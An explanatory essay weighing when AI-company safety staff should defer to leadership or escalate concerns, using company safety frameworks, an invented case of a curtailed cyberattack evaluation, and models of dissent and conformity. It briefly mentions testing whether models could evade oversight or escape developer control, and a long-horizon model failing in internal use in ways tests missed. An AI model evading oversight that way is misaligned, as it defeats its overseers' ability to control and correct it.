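# When Safety-Minded Employees at AI Companies Should Defer to Leadership and When They Should Push Back

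## The choice facing a worried employee

Frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They employ people to find out whether a new model could do serious harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks, or escaping its developer's control. These employees do not usually decide what happens to the model, and sometimes they conclude that those who do are making a dangerous mistake. They can then carry out the decision anyway, keep opposing it, or take the concern to someone independent of management.

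Engineers, doctors and soldiers have long faced versions of this choice. At AI companies, the evidence is newer, experts disagree about how to interpret it, and much of it concerns models that nobody outside the companies has used. In November 2026, for instance, news outlets reported alarm among staff about unreleased models.

### Who decides

A company makes at least three decisions about a powerful model: whether to keep training it, whether to let its own staff use it, and whether to release it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) has separate precautions for each stage. Researchers keep the model in a closed-off environment during research. They test and monitor its behaviour during internal use and guard against large-scale misuse after release.

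The companies also publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and what they must do when a model reaches a set level of risk. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them, and the framework explicitly gives the group no power to "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was under way, so these details may change.

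Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, in charge of judging whether a risk assessment is good enough and settling any training or release plans that follow from it. They then send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a say over who sits on the board. The board and the trust must approve the risk assessment themselves only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the danger rivals already create.

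At OpenAI and Anthropic, safety staff advise and executives decide, but Google's published documents do not make clear whether the same is true there. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, while a council of senior managers and directors of Google's parent company, Alphabet, advises on long-term risks. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires "the appropriate governance function" to accept the remaining risk before a release, but does not specify who that is.

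The checks are strictest at release. Google requires a finding that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level before it releases a dangerous model to the public. For models that could speed up AI research or evade human oversight, it requires the same finding before high-risk internal use, such as automating that research. For further training, it requires only adequate security around the model. OpenAI's requirements depend on how dangerous the model is. A model at its High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical, the top level, also needs them during development.

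OpenAI had no Critical models when it wrote that rule. In September 2026, its *Path to Astra* announced that one of its models had reached Critical for cybersecurity. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI offered this as early guidance and was still working on a framework to codify it. For now, an employee worried about a training run has fewer rules to cite than one worried about a launch.

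### What each side can see

Evaluators, the staff who test models for dangerous abilities, see how many attempts the model had, what tools it could use, and how close its failed attempts came to succeeding. Leadership mostly gets a summary. At OpenAI, staff compile the results of automated tests, with "any noteworthy observations", into a report for the advisory group, whose recommendation then goes to the chief executive. A detail reaches leadership only if someone at each stage thinks it worth passing on. Some details matter a great deal, because a test shows only what a model did with the effort the testers put in. OpenAI treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do.

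Several layers of management may separate an employee from the company's top leaders. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). A spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety. On either account, an evaluator's finding that follows the reporting line to the top passes through at least a research leader and the head of safety.

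Staff who work with a model also learn things about it that no test has shown. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in ways the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI then paused access while it built new tests and better monitoring.

*Researchers United?*, an early 2025 Brookings commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that staff may spot risks sooner than leaders because they have less ego at stake in changing their minds and less reason to maximise the share price at all costs. This is an investor's impression, checked in conversations with staff at several companies. The commentary concedes that the line between worker and owner is blurred at AI companies, which weakens the point about share prices.

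Leaders have information from across teams. An evaluator may know that a model can plan a cyberattack without knowing how reliably the company's safeguards catch people who ask it to. OpenAI's advisory group considers both the model's abilities and the safeguards, along with the danger that other companies' models already pose. Executives are also more likely to know the lawyers' advice, the state of talks with governments and how long the company's money will last, and they can't share all of that widely.

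Employees can close part of this gap. OpenAI lets them request a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material. Anthropic promises to show its full risk reports to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to all staff with regular clearance.

### An invented case

An example will help, and later sections return to it. It is invented.

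An evaluator at a frontier AI company is testing whether a new model can break into a well-defended computer network without human help. Her plan calls for 300 attempts. A week before the launch, a manager ends the test after 100 attempts, none of which succeeded. The manager's summary for leadership says that the model carried out no successful attacks, but does not mention that 300 attempts were planned. The evaluator believes the manager cut the test short to protect the launch date.

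Nine colleagues saw some of the same evidence. Two helped run the attempts. A third noticed in the logs that the later attempts got further than the early ones. A fourth heard the manager talk about the schedule, and the other five saw the plan, the summary or both. Nobody has combined the evidence, and the evaluator does not know which of the nine are worried.

Leadership may have a good answer, but she isn't in a position to know. Perhaps an outside firm ran a similar test last month, or another team needed the computers for something more urgent.

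### Facts, acceptable risk and rules

What exactly is she objecting to? It could be any of three things, and the right response may depend on which.

She may disagree with leadership about the facts, namely whether the model can break into the network. More evidence can in principle settle this. If every attempt has the same chance of success, independently of the others, and none of n attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as roughly 3/n (the usual 95% upper limit). That limit is about 3% after 100 failures and would have been about 1% after 300. The full test would therefore have narrowed the uncertainty, though an attacker who can try a thousand times might get through at either rate. The colleague saw the later attempts getting further, which is more worrying because it suggests that the chance of success was not constant and that the formula may be too reassuring.

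Real disputes are rarely this clear-cut. OpenAI uses "holistic judgment" as well as test scores to decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and Google concedes that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis", so two competent people can disagree about the same logs.

Suppose instead that everyone accepts the 3% ceiling and the chief executive wants to launch anyway. The disagreement is then about acceptable risk, and another 200 attempts might not resolve it. Both sides are weighing a possible disaster against the benefits of the model and the burden of more caution, which can be substantial. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Neither the evaluator's skill at testing nor the chief executive's position confers special authority on how much danger the public should bear, and the company profits from the launch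 while outsiders carry much of the risk.

A disagreement about rules is about whether the company broke its own policy or the law. Someone outside the dispute can check the decision against the written rule. If the company's safety framework requires the complete test before launch, the evaluator can complain without having to be right about the model. Companies have set up reporting channels for such complaints. Any OpenAI employee can report a suspected violation of the framework, and Anthropic accepts anonymous reports of noncompliance and commits to investigating them. An employee who thinks a launch is reckless but within the rules has no violation to report.

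Rules are less solid than they look, however, because the company interprets them. At Anthropic the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgment calls on what the policy means. Some rules also contain the very judgment in dispute. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its obligations under Californian and European law, forbids deployment when the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, so anyone who alleges a breach must first win the argument about what is acceptable. (Where the law stands behind a safety framework, breaking the framework may also be grounds for a report to a regulator.)

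A company can also change its rules. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* covers one such change, from February 2026. Anthropic had pledged to stop training a model that reached a set threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. It replaced that pledge with more flexible responses, arguing in part that a unilateral commitment made little sense while competitors pressed ahead. The current policy still commits Anthropic to delay in some circumstances, including when it has a clear lead over its rivals and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But an employee who thought the old pledge was right could no longer accuse the company of breaking it, and could only disagree with the company about how much risk was acceptable.

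### The steps open to her

The evaluator has more options than obeying or going to the press. In rough order of what they cost her, they are:

1. Silence. She helps to prepare the launch and mentions nothing. This costs her nothing now, and leadership never learns about the missing attempts.
2. A private word. She tells her manager or a trusted executive. It is quick and friendly, and it leaves no record.
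3. A written objection. She sets out the numbers in a memo, so nobody can later plead ignorance. At Anthropic, internal feedback on a risk report goes to the chief executive and then to the board and the trust, so a memo can travel upward without its author going over anyone's head. But the reports come out every three to six months and may not coincide with a launch.
4. Escalation to the board. She goes past the chief executive to the people who can overrule the decision. Her managers will probably find out.
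5. A joint letter. She asks the nine colleagues to sign. Ten names are harder to dismiss than one, but she must first reveal her concern to people who may not share it, and every signatory takes a risk.
6. Refusal to do the work. She declines to sign off on the test or to help with the launch. The company may dismiss her, or simply give the task to someone else.
7. Resignation. She gives up her salary, possibly some of her shares, and her view of the evidence.
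8. A report to a regulator. She takes the matter to a government agency, which may or may not have the power and expertise to act. The law may protect her, depending on where she works and what she reports.
9. Public disclosure. She tells a journalist or publishes the evidence herself. She risks a lawsuit and her career in the industry, and the details could help an attacker.

The order will not hold for everyone. Resigning is much harder for a researcher whose visa depends on the job than for one with savings and three job offers. Good legal protection can make reporting to a regulator safer than refusing to work.

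Deferring means stating a concern once through normal channels, if at all, and then carrying out the decision. Pushing back means continuing to oppose the decision after leadership has made it. An employee who sends a memo opposing a plan before the decision is giving ordinary advice and can still defer, but sending it afterward is pushing back.

AI company staff have already taken several of the riskier steps. In a commentary, Brookings lists open letters for better whistleblower protection, a request that the US Securities and Exchange Commission investigate an employer, resignations, and a mass threat to leave that brought back a chief executive whom the board had fired. Brookings attributes this influence to the small number of people who can build these models, which makes companies fear losing them. But restoring a leader is different from stopping a launch, and Brookings acknowledges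 that perhaps no single employee can stop a release. Leaders control the budgets, and others will replace those who quit.

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, provides the standard vocabulary for such choices. People unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or try to change it by complaining (voice). Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, makes them slower to leave and can lead them to speak up instead. A credible threat to leave gives a complaint more force, but where leaving is easy, those who care most about quality may go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. Resignation is exit, and most of the other steps are voice, aimed at listeners further and further from the evaluator's own manager.

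### Three answers

One view is that the evaluator should defer, reporting the shortened test once and then helping with the launch, because leaders know more about the overall situation and a company cannot work if each employee acts on a private judgment of danger. A second view is that she should keep objecting, and take more drastic steps as the danger grows, because leaders have strong reasons to launch and may never hear the bad news otherwise. A third view is that she should take her concern to an independent overseer, a person or body that does not depend on her managers and can collect what the nine colleagues saw and weigh it together.

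## The case for deferring to leadership

The AI company staff who come closest to this view argue that a worried employee usually achieves more by working within the company, choosing which disagreements to press and accepting decisions that go the other way. Three of them explained why at length in autumn 2025. Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, did so on the podcast of the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, as did Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, explained why he was joining a company whose leaders he partly disagreed with.

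They are not neutral, least of all Karnofsky, whose wife co-founded Anthropic, but they are not complacent either. Karnofsky calls the situation terrifying and thinks the world would probably pause AI development if everyone shared his views. Their reasoning supports deferring to leadership in most disputes, though they don't take it that far themselves.

### What leaders know

Suppose leaders have all of the evaluator's evidence, plus the lawyers' advice, the security briefings and what the company knows about its rivals. If they still conclude that the launch is safe, it is most likely because they know something she doesn't, so their disagreement is a reason for her to doubt her own view.

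Nanda thinks people in AI safety are generally overconfident about how the future will go, which gives staff another reason for modesty. He refuses to state his own probability of catastrophe in public, partly because listeners might mistake skill at one kind of research for skill at forecasting. The evaluator may be excellent at testing whether a model can break into a network but poor at predicting how attackers, competitors and governments will behave once the model is released.

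But the argument only works if leaders have the evaluator's evidence as well as their own, and the manager's summary left out the 200 missing attempts. So neither side has much reason to back down because of the other's conclusion. At most, the argument gives the evaluator reason to tell the chief executive about the missing attempts, ask whether anything else addresses her concern, and take a good answer seriously. An executive can say "there was another test, and I can't show it to you" without revealing much. But the evaluator can't check this, and an executive who wants to protect a launch has a reason to say it.

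Leaders' wider information is a stronger reason to defer in disputes about facts than in disputes about acceptable risk. It can still matter in the second kind, because a delay achieves less if a rival will release a similar model next month.

### Someone has to decide

Nanda describes a large company as a collection of people with delegated powers, who pass important disagreements up to more senior people until they reach someone who can settle them. If employees don't treat that person's decision as final, the disagreement never ends. A model launch involves hundreds of judgment calls, and a company that reopened each one whenever somebody objected would struggle to ship anything, including its safeguards.

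Amazon lists "disagree and commit" among its leadership principles. Orange Pill Wiki's *Disagree and Commit* credits the practice to the management writer Patrick Lencioni and divides it into two steps. First, the group engages with everyone's views rather than merely tolerating them. Then, once someone has decided, everyone carries out the decision with full conviction, including those who argued against it. If those who disagreed make only a half-hearted effort and the plan fails, nobody can tell whether the plan or the lack of effort was to blame. An evaluator who lost the argument over a launch can still build good monitoring for it, and the public is safer if she does.

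Leaders can easily demand commitment without first hearing the disagreement. In early 2025 Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told an employee unhappy about changes to company policy (not about AI safety) that "you can leave or disagree and commit", TechStory reported. Bosworth pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg had spent quite a while talking the changes through, but explaining a decision to staff is different from hearing them before making it. Anthropic may do better. AllMind's *At Anthropic, disagreeing with the CEO is encouraged, says executive* reports that Amol Avasarala, the company's head of growth, says employees are encouraged to disagree openly with leaders, including the chief executive. But he is praising his own employer, and his account doesn't show how often the disagreement changes anything.

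Even after employees' objections get a fair hearing, committing to leadership's decision makes most sense when a mistake will be noticed and the company can undo it. A company can withdraw a disappointing feature. It can also withdraw a model, but it can't undo an attack that the model has already helped someone carry out. Leaders' accountability also offers less protection than it seems to, because removing a chief executive who misjudged a catastrophic risk does nothing for the people harmed.

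A decision is most needed in disputes about how much risk is acceptable, because more evidence may never settle them. The need is weaker in disputes about facts, since the company could often just finish the test. But the need for somebody to decide doesn't show that it should be the chief executive.

### Influence as something to spend

Nanda's main advice is to become a "neutral, trusted technical advisor" whom decision-makers consult because they see that person as competent and not ideological. He wants DeepMind's safety team to call out scaremongering so that people listen when the team says something is a real concern. He cites his manager, Rohin Shah, who he thinks has been very influential in making the company safer, largely through this approach.

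An adviser's record affects how much leadership can learn from her objections. Suppose 5% of launches are dangerous. An evaluator who objects to every launch tells leadership nothing, because the chance of danger after her objection is still 5%. Suppose a colleague objects to 90% of dangerous launches and 10% of safe ones. When he objects, the chance of danger rises to about 32% (0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095)), so a busy executive would be right to give his objections more weight.

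But this rewards accuracy, which isn't the same as objecting rarely. If dangerous launches became common, an accurate adviser would object often. The case for rationing objections also depends on leaders tiring of being contradicted, even by people who turn out to be right. Most bosses probably do, but that is a fault in them, and the worse it is, the less reason there is to trust their judgment.

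Nanda and Karnofsky also want safety staff to make the safer option easy to adopt. Nanda says decision-makers more readily accept a technique when someone has already written the code, shown that it works and checked that it doesn't get in the way of ordinary users. Karnofsky sees many measures that would reduce risk without making a company fall behind its competitors, and he is content to make the situation "better" without making it good. This advice is sensible for someone who wants better monitoring, but it offers much less to someone who thinks a launch should not happen, because stopping a launch always requires a substantial sacrifice from the company.

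Most employees may have little influence to save, so a junior evaluator who stays quiet to protect her standing may be protecting very little. Nanda's interviewer raised a concern from Beth Barnes, who runs the AI testing organisation METR, that many technical people join AI companies hoping to steer big decisions, but then spend their time on research and lack the skills for internal politics. Nanda partly agreed, saying that most people who improve safety at DeepMind do it by producing good research that supports a few senior colleagues.

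Staff can sometimes get around the limit by acting together, as Brookings argues, claiming that researchers hold more power than chief executives. In July 2026, 1,134 people at frontier AI companies, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI, signed a statement on slowing AI development, according to akrolsmir's copy of the signatory list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Signing was probably not very risky, since chief scientists signed too, and backing a general statement is easier than opposing a particular launch. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), however, a former employee who wanted to oppose Google's contracts with the US Department of Homeland Security judged that sit-ins, strikes and even mass resignations would not work. Google had already ignored a large petition.

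Employees who save their influence must also decide when to use it. Nanda and Karnofsky gave their advice about a year before OpenAI announced a model at its Critical level for cybersecurity. An employee who has been saving credibility for a dangerous moment needs some idea of what that moment would look like. Otherwise, there will always be a reason to wait for the next launch.

The case for deferring is strongest when the dispute is about how much risk to accept and leadership has already heard the employee's objection, because repeating a value judgment gives nobody new information. It is weaker when the dispute is about facts, since leadership should hear a new test result even from someone who complained recently.

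### Staying inside

An employee who resigns can't run the next test, and her replacement may worry less about safety. An employee can also lose influence without resigning if her managers stop inviting her to meetings. According to a former researcher quoted in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left by August 2024. Those departures left fewer people inside the company to raise concerns.

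Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic show how someone can work at a company without endorsing everything it does. He expected to be more worried than most of its leaders and staff about misalignment, the danger that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. He also thought he might push harder for regulation. He still judged that the company probably did more good than harm, because a leading developer can set standards for testing, share credible evidence of danger and support good rules. He added that this judgment was not decisive, since someone can do good work at a company that is bad for the world overall.

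Carlsmith also acknowledges the risks. Colleagues can slowly change what a person believes, owning shares can make them too eager for the company to succeed, and the presence of safety researchers can lead outsiders to trust a company more than they should. As precautions, he agreed in advance that he needed Anthropic's approval only for writing about his work there, planned his finances so that he could afford to leave, and said that being unable to write what he wanted would be a strong reason to leave. Some who stayed for a while later left, including Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic. He resigned in February 2026 with a letter about how hard it was to let values govern actions, as reported in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

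This is an argument against resigning and against steps likely to get someone fired, not for dropping the subject. The evaluator can keep her job and still write a memo, and possibly a second one. If leaders know that she will never leave, they lose one reason to listen, as Hirschman's account of exit and voice implies. The argument applies to all three kinds of disagreement, but not very strongly, because it rules out so few of the steps open to her.

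### The unilateralist's curse

Public disclosure raises a problem that would remain even if every employee were honest, well informed and indifferent to the company's profits. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes situations in which any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. If each person acts on their own judgment, the group will take the step too often, because one person's misjudgment is enough to make it happen.

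Suppose 50 employees know a company secret whose publication would do more harm than good. Each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it should be published, and their errors are independent.

- The chance that a given employee judges correctly is 0.95.
- The chance that all 50 judge correctly is 0.95 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 0.08.
- The chance that at least one gets it wrong, and publishes, is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

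If N people each have a chance p of error, the chance that at least one of them errs is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For the evaluator and her nine colleagues, it would be about 40%. This is a problem even though nobody in the example is reckless, because the most convinced person settles the matter and is often the most mistaken. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder tends to be whoever overestimated the prize the most.

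"The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes a "principle of conformity", under which someone in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. It suggests three ways to do this. The first is for people to share their evidence and reasoning. If that fails or isn't possible, each can discount their own estimate by asking, "If I turn out to be the keenest of all of us, what should I believe?" In the paper's model, where errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a sole decision-maker should go ahead whenever the estimated benefit is above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two people and to 1 with four. The third way, which the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought", is for people to keep their beliefs but leave the decision to a group or an institution.

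The paper supports deferring to the chief executive less than that last option suggests. The authors point out that letting the tallest person decide would also lift the curse, since height has nothing to do with optimism. But this would not correct the tallest person's mistakes, and letting a chief executive decide alone has the same benefit and the same weakness. A majority vote does better. If ten people each have an independent 5% chance of error, the chance that six or more are wrong is about three in a million.

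All of this depends on the employees making independent errors. If all 50 rely on the same misleading summary, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the 92% falls towards 5%. This weakens the curse, but it also makes conforming less valuable, because the employees may agree only because they share the same mistake. Any of the evaluator's colleagues who saw only the manager's summary would sincerely vote that nothing was wrong.

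Conforming is also difficult when the group can't confer. An employee who asked nine colleagues whether they would go to a journalist could be fired before she had decided anything. The authors suggest imagining how the others would vote instead, which they think would help somewhat even if people tend to overestimate how many agree with them. At a secretive company, people seem at least as likely to underestimate it, because ten worried employees could each take the others' silence for contentment and conclude that they were alone.

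Another reason to wait is that an employee who keeps quiet today can usually speak next month, but one who publishes a secret can't take it back. This reason is weaker when the launch itself can't be undone, for example because the company is about to let anyone download the model. The unilateralist's curse also applies to blocking. If a launch needed ten signatures and each signatory had a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, a safe launch would be blocked about 40% of the time. That is a good reason not to give every evaluator a veto, but a wrongly delayed launch can still go ahead later.

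Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour their principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. The blog post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that other pressures may already have held people back too much, so the curse brought the amount of action closer to the right level. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) develops the second point, arguing that if people already conform by instinct, a deliberate rule of conformity could make them conform too much. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* adds that people who allow for their own fallibility largely avoid the problem.

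The worry about overshooting seems particularly relevant to AI companies. The 92% figure is based on the assumption that everyone who believes in disclosure goes through with it, but many will keep quiet because disclosure can harm them.

Companies can be unilateralists too. If five developers each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, the chance that at least one would release it would be about 23%. The paper makes the same point about countries, where deferring to national law leaves the decision to the most optimistic nation. An employee who defers to the most optimistic company may be helping the kind of actor the principle is meant to restrain.

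The unilateralist's curse is a serious argument against going public alone, whether the dispute is about facts or acceptable risk. It barely applies to a memo or a complaint to the board, because those leave the decision with someone else.

### When the company has broken a rule

Every part of this case weakens if leadership has broken the company's own policy or the law. Leaders may know of an exception that the employee doesn't, but someone independent can check that. Someone has to make the final decision, but that doesn't excuse ignoring the rules, which are partly how the decision-maker is held accountable. Pointing to a written requirement should also use up less goodwill than offering another opinion about risk, and the company may have invited employees to do it. The Raising Concerns Policy that OpenAI published in January 2026 protects employees who raise issues about AI safety,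 the law or company policies. Even the principle of conformity, which is to defer to existing institutions, would often mean following the law over the chief executive.

The best reply comes from Karnofsky, who thinks it unwise for AI companies to make ironclad promises, because conditions change and a promise may later look like a mistake. He would judge a company by its overall conduct compared with its rivals, and by that standard one missed requirement isn't enough to withdraw trust. (He also says that nobody needs to trust an AI company at all.) But a bad rule is a reason to change the rule openly, as Anthropic did with its training pledge in February 2026, and a good overall record doesn't replace the 200 missing attempts.

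Nanda's own strategy depends on leaders following the rules. He likes safety frameworks because they create "managed crises". When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model set off an early warning for cyberattack skills, people at the company worked on safeguards before the model reached the more dangerous threshold, and no safety researcher had to use up goodwill to persuade them. If leaders skip such a step and the staff who notice say nothing, people will take the next warning less seriously, and the trusted advisers will have only their personal influence to rely on.

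## The case for pushing back

People who favour pushing back doubt that leaders will weigh the evidence fairly, which the case for deferring depends on. A chief executive can be honest and well informed and still have strong incentives to conclude that a launch is safe. The same incentives affect who joins the company, what staff tell their bosses and who stays. If they are right, an employee who raises a concern once and then drops it has often done too little, and she should be willing to go further as the possible harm grows.

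### Leaders' conflicts of interest

*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* (Kovarik, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI company that must choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world and the certain loss of a fifth of its market share. The risky option has no benefits, and everyone knows it. The choice is easy for humanity, but a company can't lose more than everything it has, so financially the end of the world is no worse for it than bankruptcy. If the company's value tracks its market share, the risky option costs it 10% of its value on average and the safe one costs it 20%, so a company that cared only about money would take the risk.

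Real executives would die in the catastrophe too, so they care about it more than this imaginary company does. The example fits better when the victims are other people, such as the patients of a hospital that hackers shut down with a model's help. Executives who own shares gain from a successful launch and bear little of that harm.

Leaders also can't claim to be unaware of the risks. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A company gives such warnings partly to protect itself from lawsuits, and it can give them without delaying a launch.

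Leaders may have a more respectable motive for accepting a risk if they think a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead. One reader of Kovarik's post thought this reasoning could be sound, but worried that people at so many companies believe theirs is the one that will use its power well. At least some of them must be wrong, and all of them have a financial reason not to ask whether they are.

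People also want to believe that their own project is safe. *Groupthink*, by the economist Roland Bénabou, models how this wish can lead to denial that spreads through a group. People in the model dislike thinking about a bad future, so they are tempted to ignore bad news. If their colleagues' denial makes the future worse for everyone, the truth becomes more painful to face and ignoring it becomes more tempting. Denial that harms others is therefore contagious. In a hierarchy, it tends to spread downward, because a leader's mistakes affect subordinates more than theirs affect the leader. This theoretical result doesn't show that any AI company is in denial, but it suggests that when colleagues agree a project is safe, denial may be the reason.

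### How a company can be more reckless than its staff

Kovarik argues that a company could take the 10% gamble even if nearly all its employees would reject it. He describes several ways this could happen without anyone acting maliciously.

The first is hiring. Suppose the true chance of disaster is 10%, and people's honest estimates range evenly from 0 to 20%. If only those who put it below 5% work at the company, their average estimate will be 2.5%, and in a staff survey everyone would say they were comfortable with the risk. A company might also favour people who are shy about speaking up.

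Dividing the work can have a similar effect. If recognising a danger requires three facts, and each of three teams knows only one of them, nobody sees the danger. The hypothetical evaluator is in roughly this position, since she and her colleagues each saw only part of the evidence.

Dissenters also face a coordination problem. If a company replaces anyone who refuses to help with a launch, those who refuse lose their jobs and the launch happens anyway. Going along can then look rational even if every employee opposes the launch. Kovarik still advises people to refuse, because replacing them takes time and their replacements are usually less skilled.

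He offers these mechanisms as proof that this is possible and says he doesn't know how much each one matters in practice. The most useful check came from an OpenAI employee who replied under the name leogao. He said that selective hiring is "very real" in his experience, and that many people who worry about human extinction refuse to join OpenAI, while those who care a lot often leave under stress. He thought most of his colleagues did not take the risk of extinction seriously. But he doubted that secrecy between teams explained much, since teams in any big company fail to talk to each other. He also thought that OpenAI rarely fired people over such concerns, and that most of those who left had felt sidelined or unhappy.

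This is one person's impression of one company, but it corrects Kovarik's picture. The colleagues who would have backed the evaluator may never have applied, or may have already left, and that is a greater danger than the company punishing her. It also weakens the argument for deferring to a consensus. If 95 out of 100 staff think a launch is safe, their agreement is much weaker evidence at a company that attracts people who think launches are safe.

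### Telling the boss what the boss already thinks

Employees who do notice a danger may still water down their reports. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed how this can happen even if the boss sincerely wants the truth. The economist Robin Hanson explains the model in *Why Yes Men*, and it goes roughly like this:

1. A boss wants to know something, such as how dangerous a model is, and already has a rough opinion.
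2. An employee could find out more by working hard at it, and the boss wants to reward that effort.
3. Nobody will ever learn the true answer, so the boss can't reward the employee for being right. The best available yardstick is how close the employee's answer comes to the boss's own.
4. The employee has some idea of what the boss thinks, and shades the answer towards it.

Suppose the evaluator's tests indicate a danger of 8 out of 10, and she guesses that her boss would say 4. She reports 6. If the boss gives both opinions equal weight, an honest report of 8 would have led to an estimate of 6. Her report leads to 5 instead, because the boss's opinion has been counted twice. A shrewd boss will suspect this but won't know how much to correct for it. Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up performance pay, accepting less effort in return for more honesty.

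Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, have since shown that a well-designed contract can, in theory, get both hard work and the truth, but this helps only if companies write such contracts. Hanson thinks Prendergast's model is also incomplete, because a boss in it should hide their opinion until the last moment, while real bosses of yes-men announce theirs. He explains this by noting that bosses have bosses too, who take disagreement below as a sign of incompetence. Even chief executives have investors and customers to impress.

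The model fits an AI company imperfectly. Its third step is too strong for everyday risks, since people will find out if an AI system starts helping ordinary criminals, but it is more realistic for rare catastrophes. If each launch carried a 2% chance of disaster, ten launches would still all pass safely about 82% of the time, so a good record doesn't show who was right. Test results are also harder to slant than opinions, but somebody still decides which results to mention. The manager's summary in the invented case was slanted even though it contained no false numbers.

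Leaders should learn more from an objection than from agreement, because staff have a reason to agree whatever they think. But leaders often dislike objections. Nextgov's *The challenge for bosses* (2013) describes an experiment in which Ethan Burris of the University of Texas gave teams of four students a supply-chain problem. Leaders often reacted badly to suggestions that their favoured plan had problems. Student teams have little at stake, though, so it's hard to know how far this applies to people deciding whether to release a dangerous model.

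### Why a leader might need sceptics

*Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) gives a reason why disagreement can improve a leader's decisions even if nobody voices it. In its two-person model of an organisation, a decision maker sees the evidence and chooses a project, and an implementer, who may not have seen the evidence, carries out the project. Each has personal preferences about which project to pursue, and "dissent" means only that these preferences differ.

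In an example with invented numbers, a leader can launch a model now or delay it, and the evidence about which plan will work is right 80% of the time. The leader values a successful launch at 5 and a successful delay at 1. The evidence favours delay.

- Launching anyway has a 20% chance of working, so it is worth 1 on average (0.2 × 5).
- Delaying has an 80% chance of working, so it is worth 0.8. The leader launches and ignores the evidence.
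- Now suppose the staff are sceptics, who will work hard on a launch only if they think it has at least a 60% chance of working, and without their effort it fails. They happily work on a delay.
- If there is a 50% chance that they see the evidence for themselves, launching against it is worth at most 0.5. Delaying is now the better choice.

The leader now has to follow the evidence to get the work done, even without having become more cautious or honest. This also helps sceptics who haven't seen the evidence, since they can take a decision to launch as a sign that the evidence supports it. Landier and colleagues weigh these benefits against the drawback of dissent, which is that people work less willingly on projects they dislike.

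The model makes "disagree and commit" look less attractive. If staff promise full effort whatever the leader decides, the leader can launch against the evidence without losing any of that effort. Some doubt about whether staff will commit gives the leader a reason to be careful.

But the model fits the engineers who build and ship a product better than it fits the evaluator, because the launch may not need the evaluator's effort. Leaders can also replace sceptics with enthusiasts, which is Kovarik's point about hiring. "Success" in the model is whatever the people inside the organisation value. A launch that earns billions and helps someone attack a power grid might count as a success, so a leader could follow the evidence about sales and neglect the evidence about harm.

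### The right to warn

Neither model helps an employee whose leaders have heard the objection and gone ahead. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn", about what should happen then. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* (2024) reprints it in full. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it. Eleven of the 13 signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda, who later advised safety staff to become trusted advisers, was the only current employee to give his name. He said he had nothing to warn about and wanted one standard for every company.

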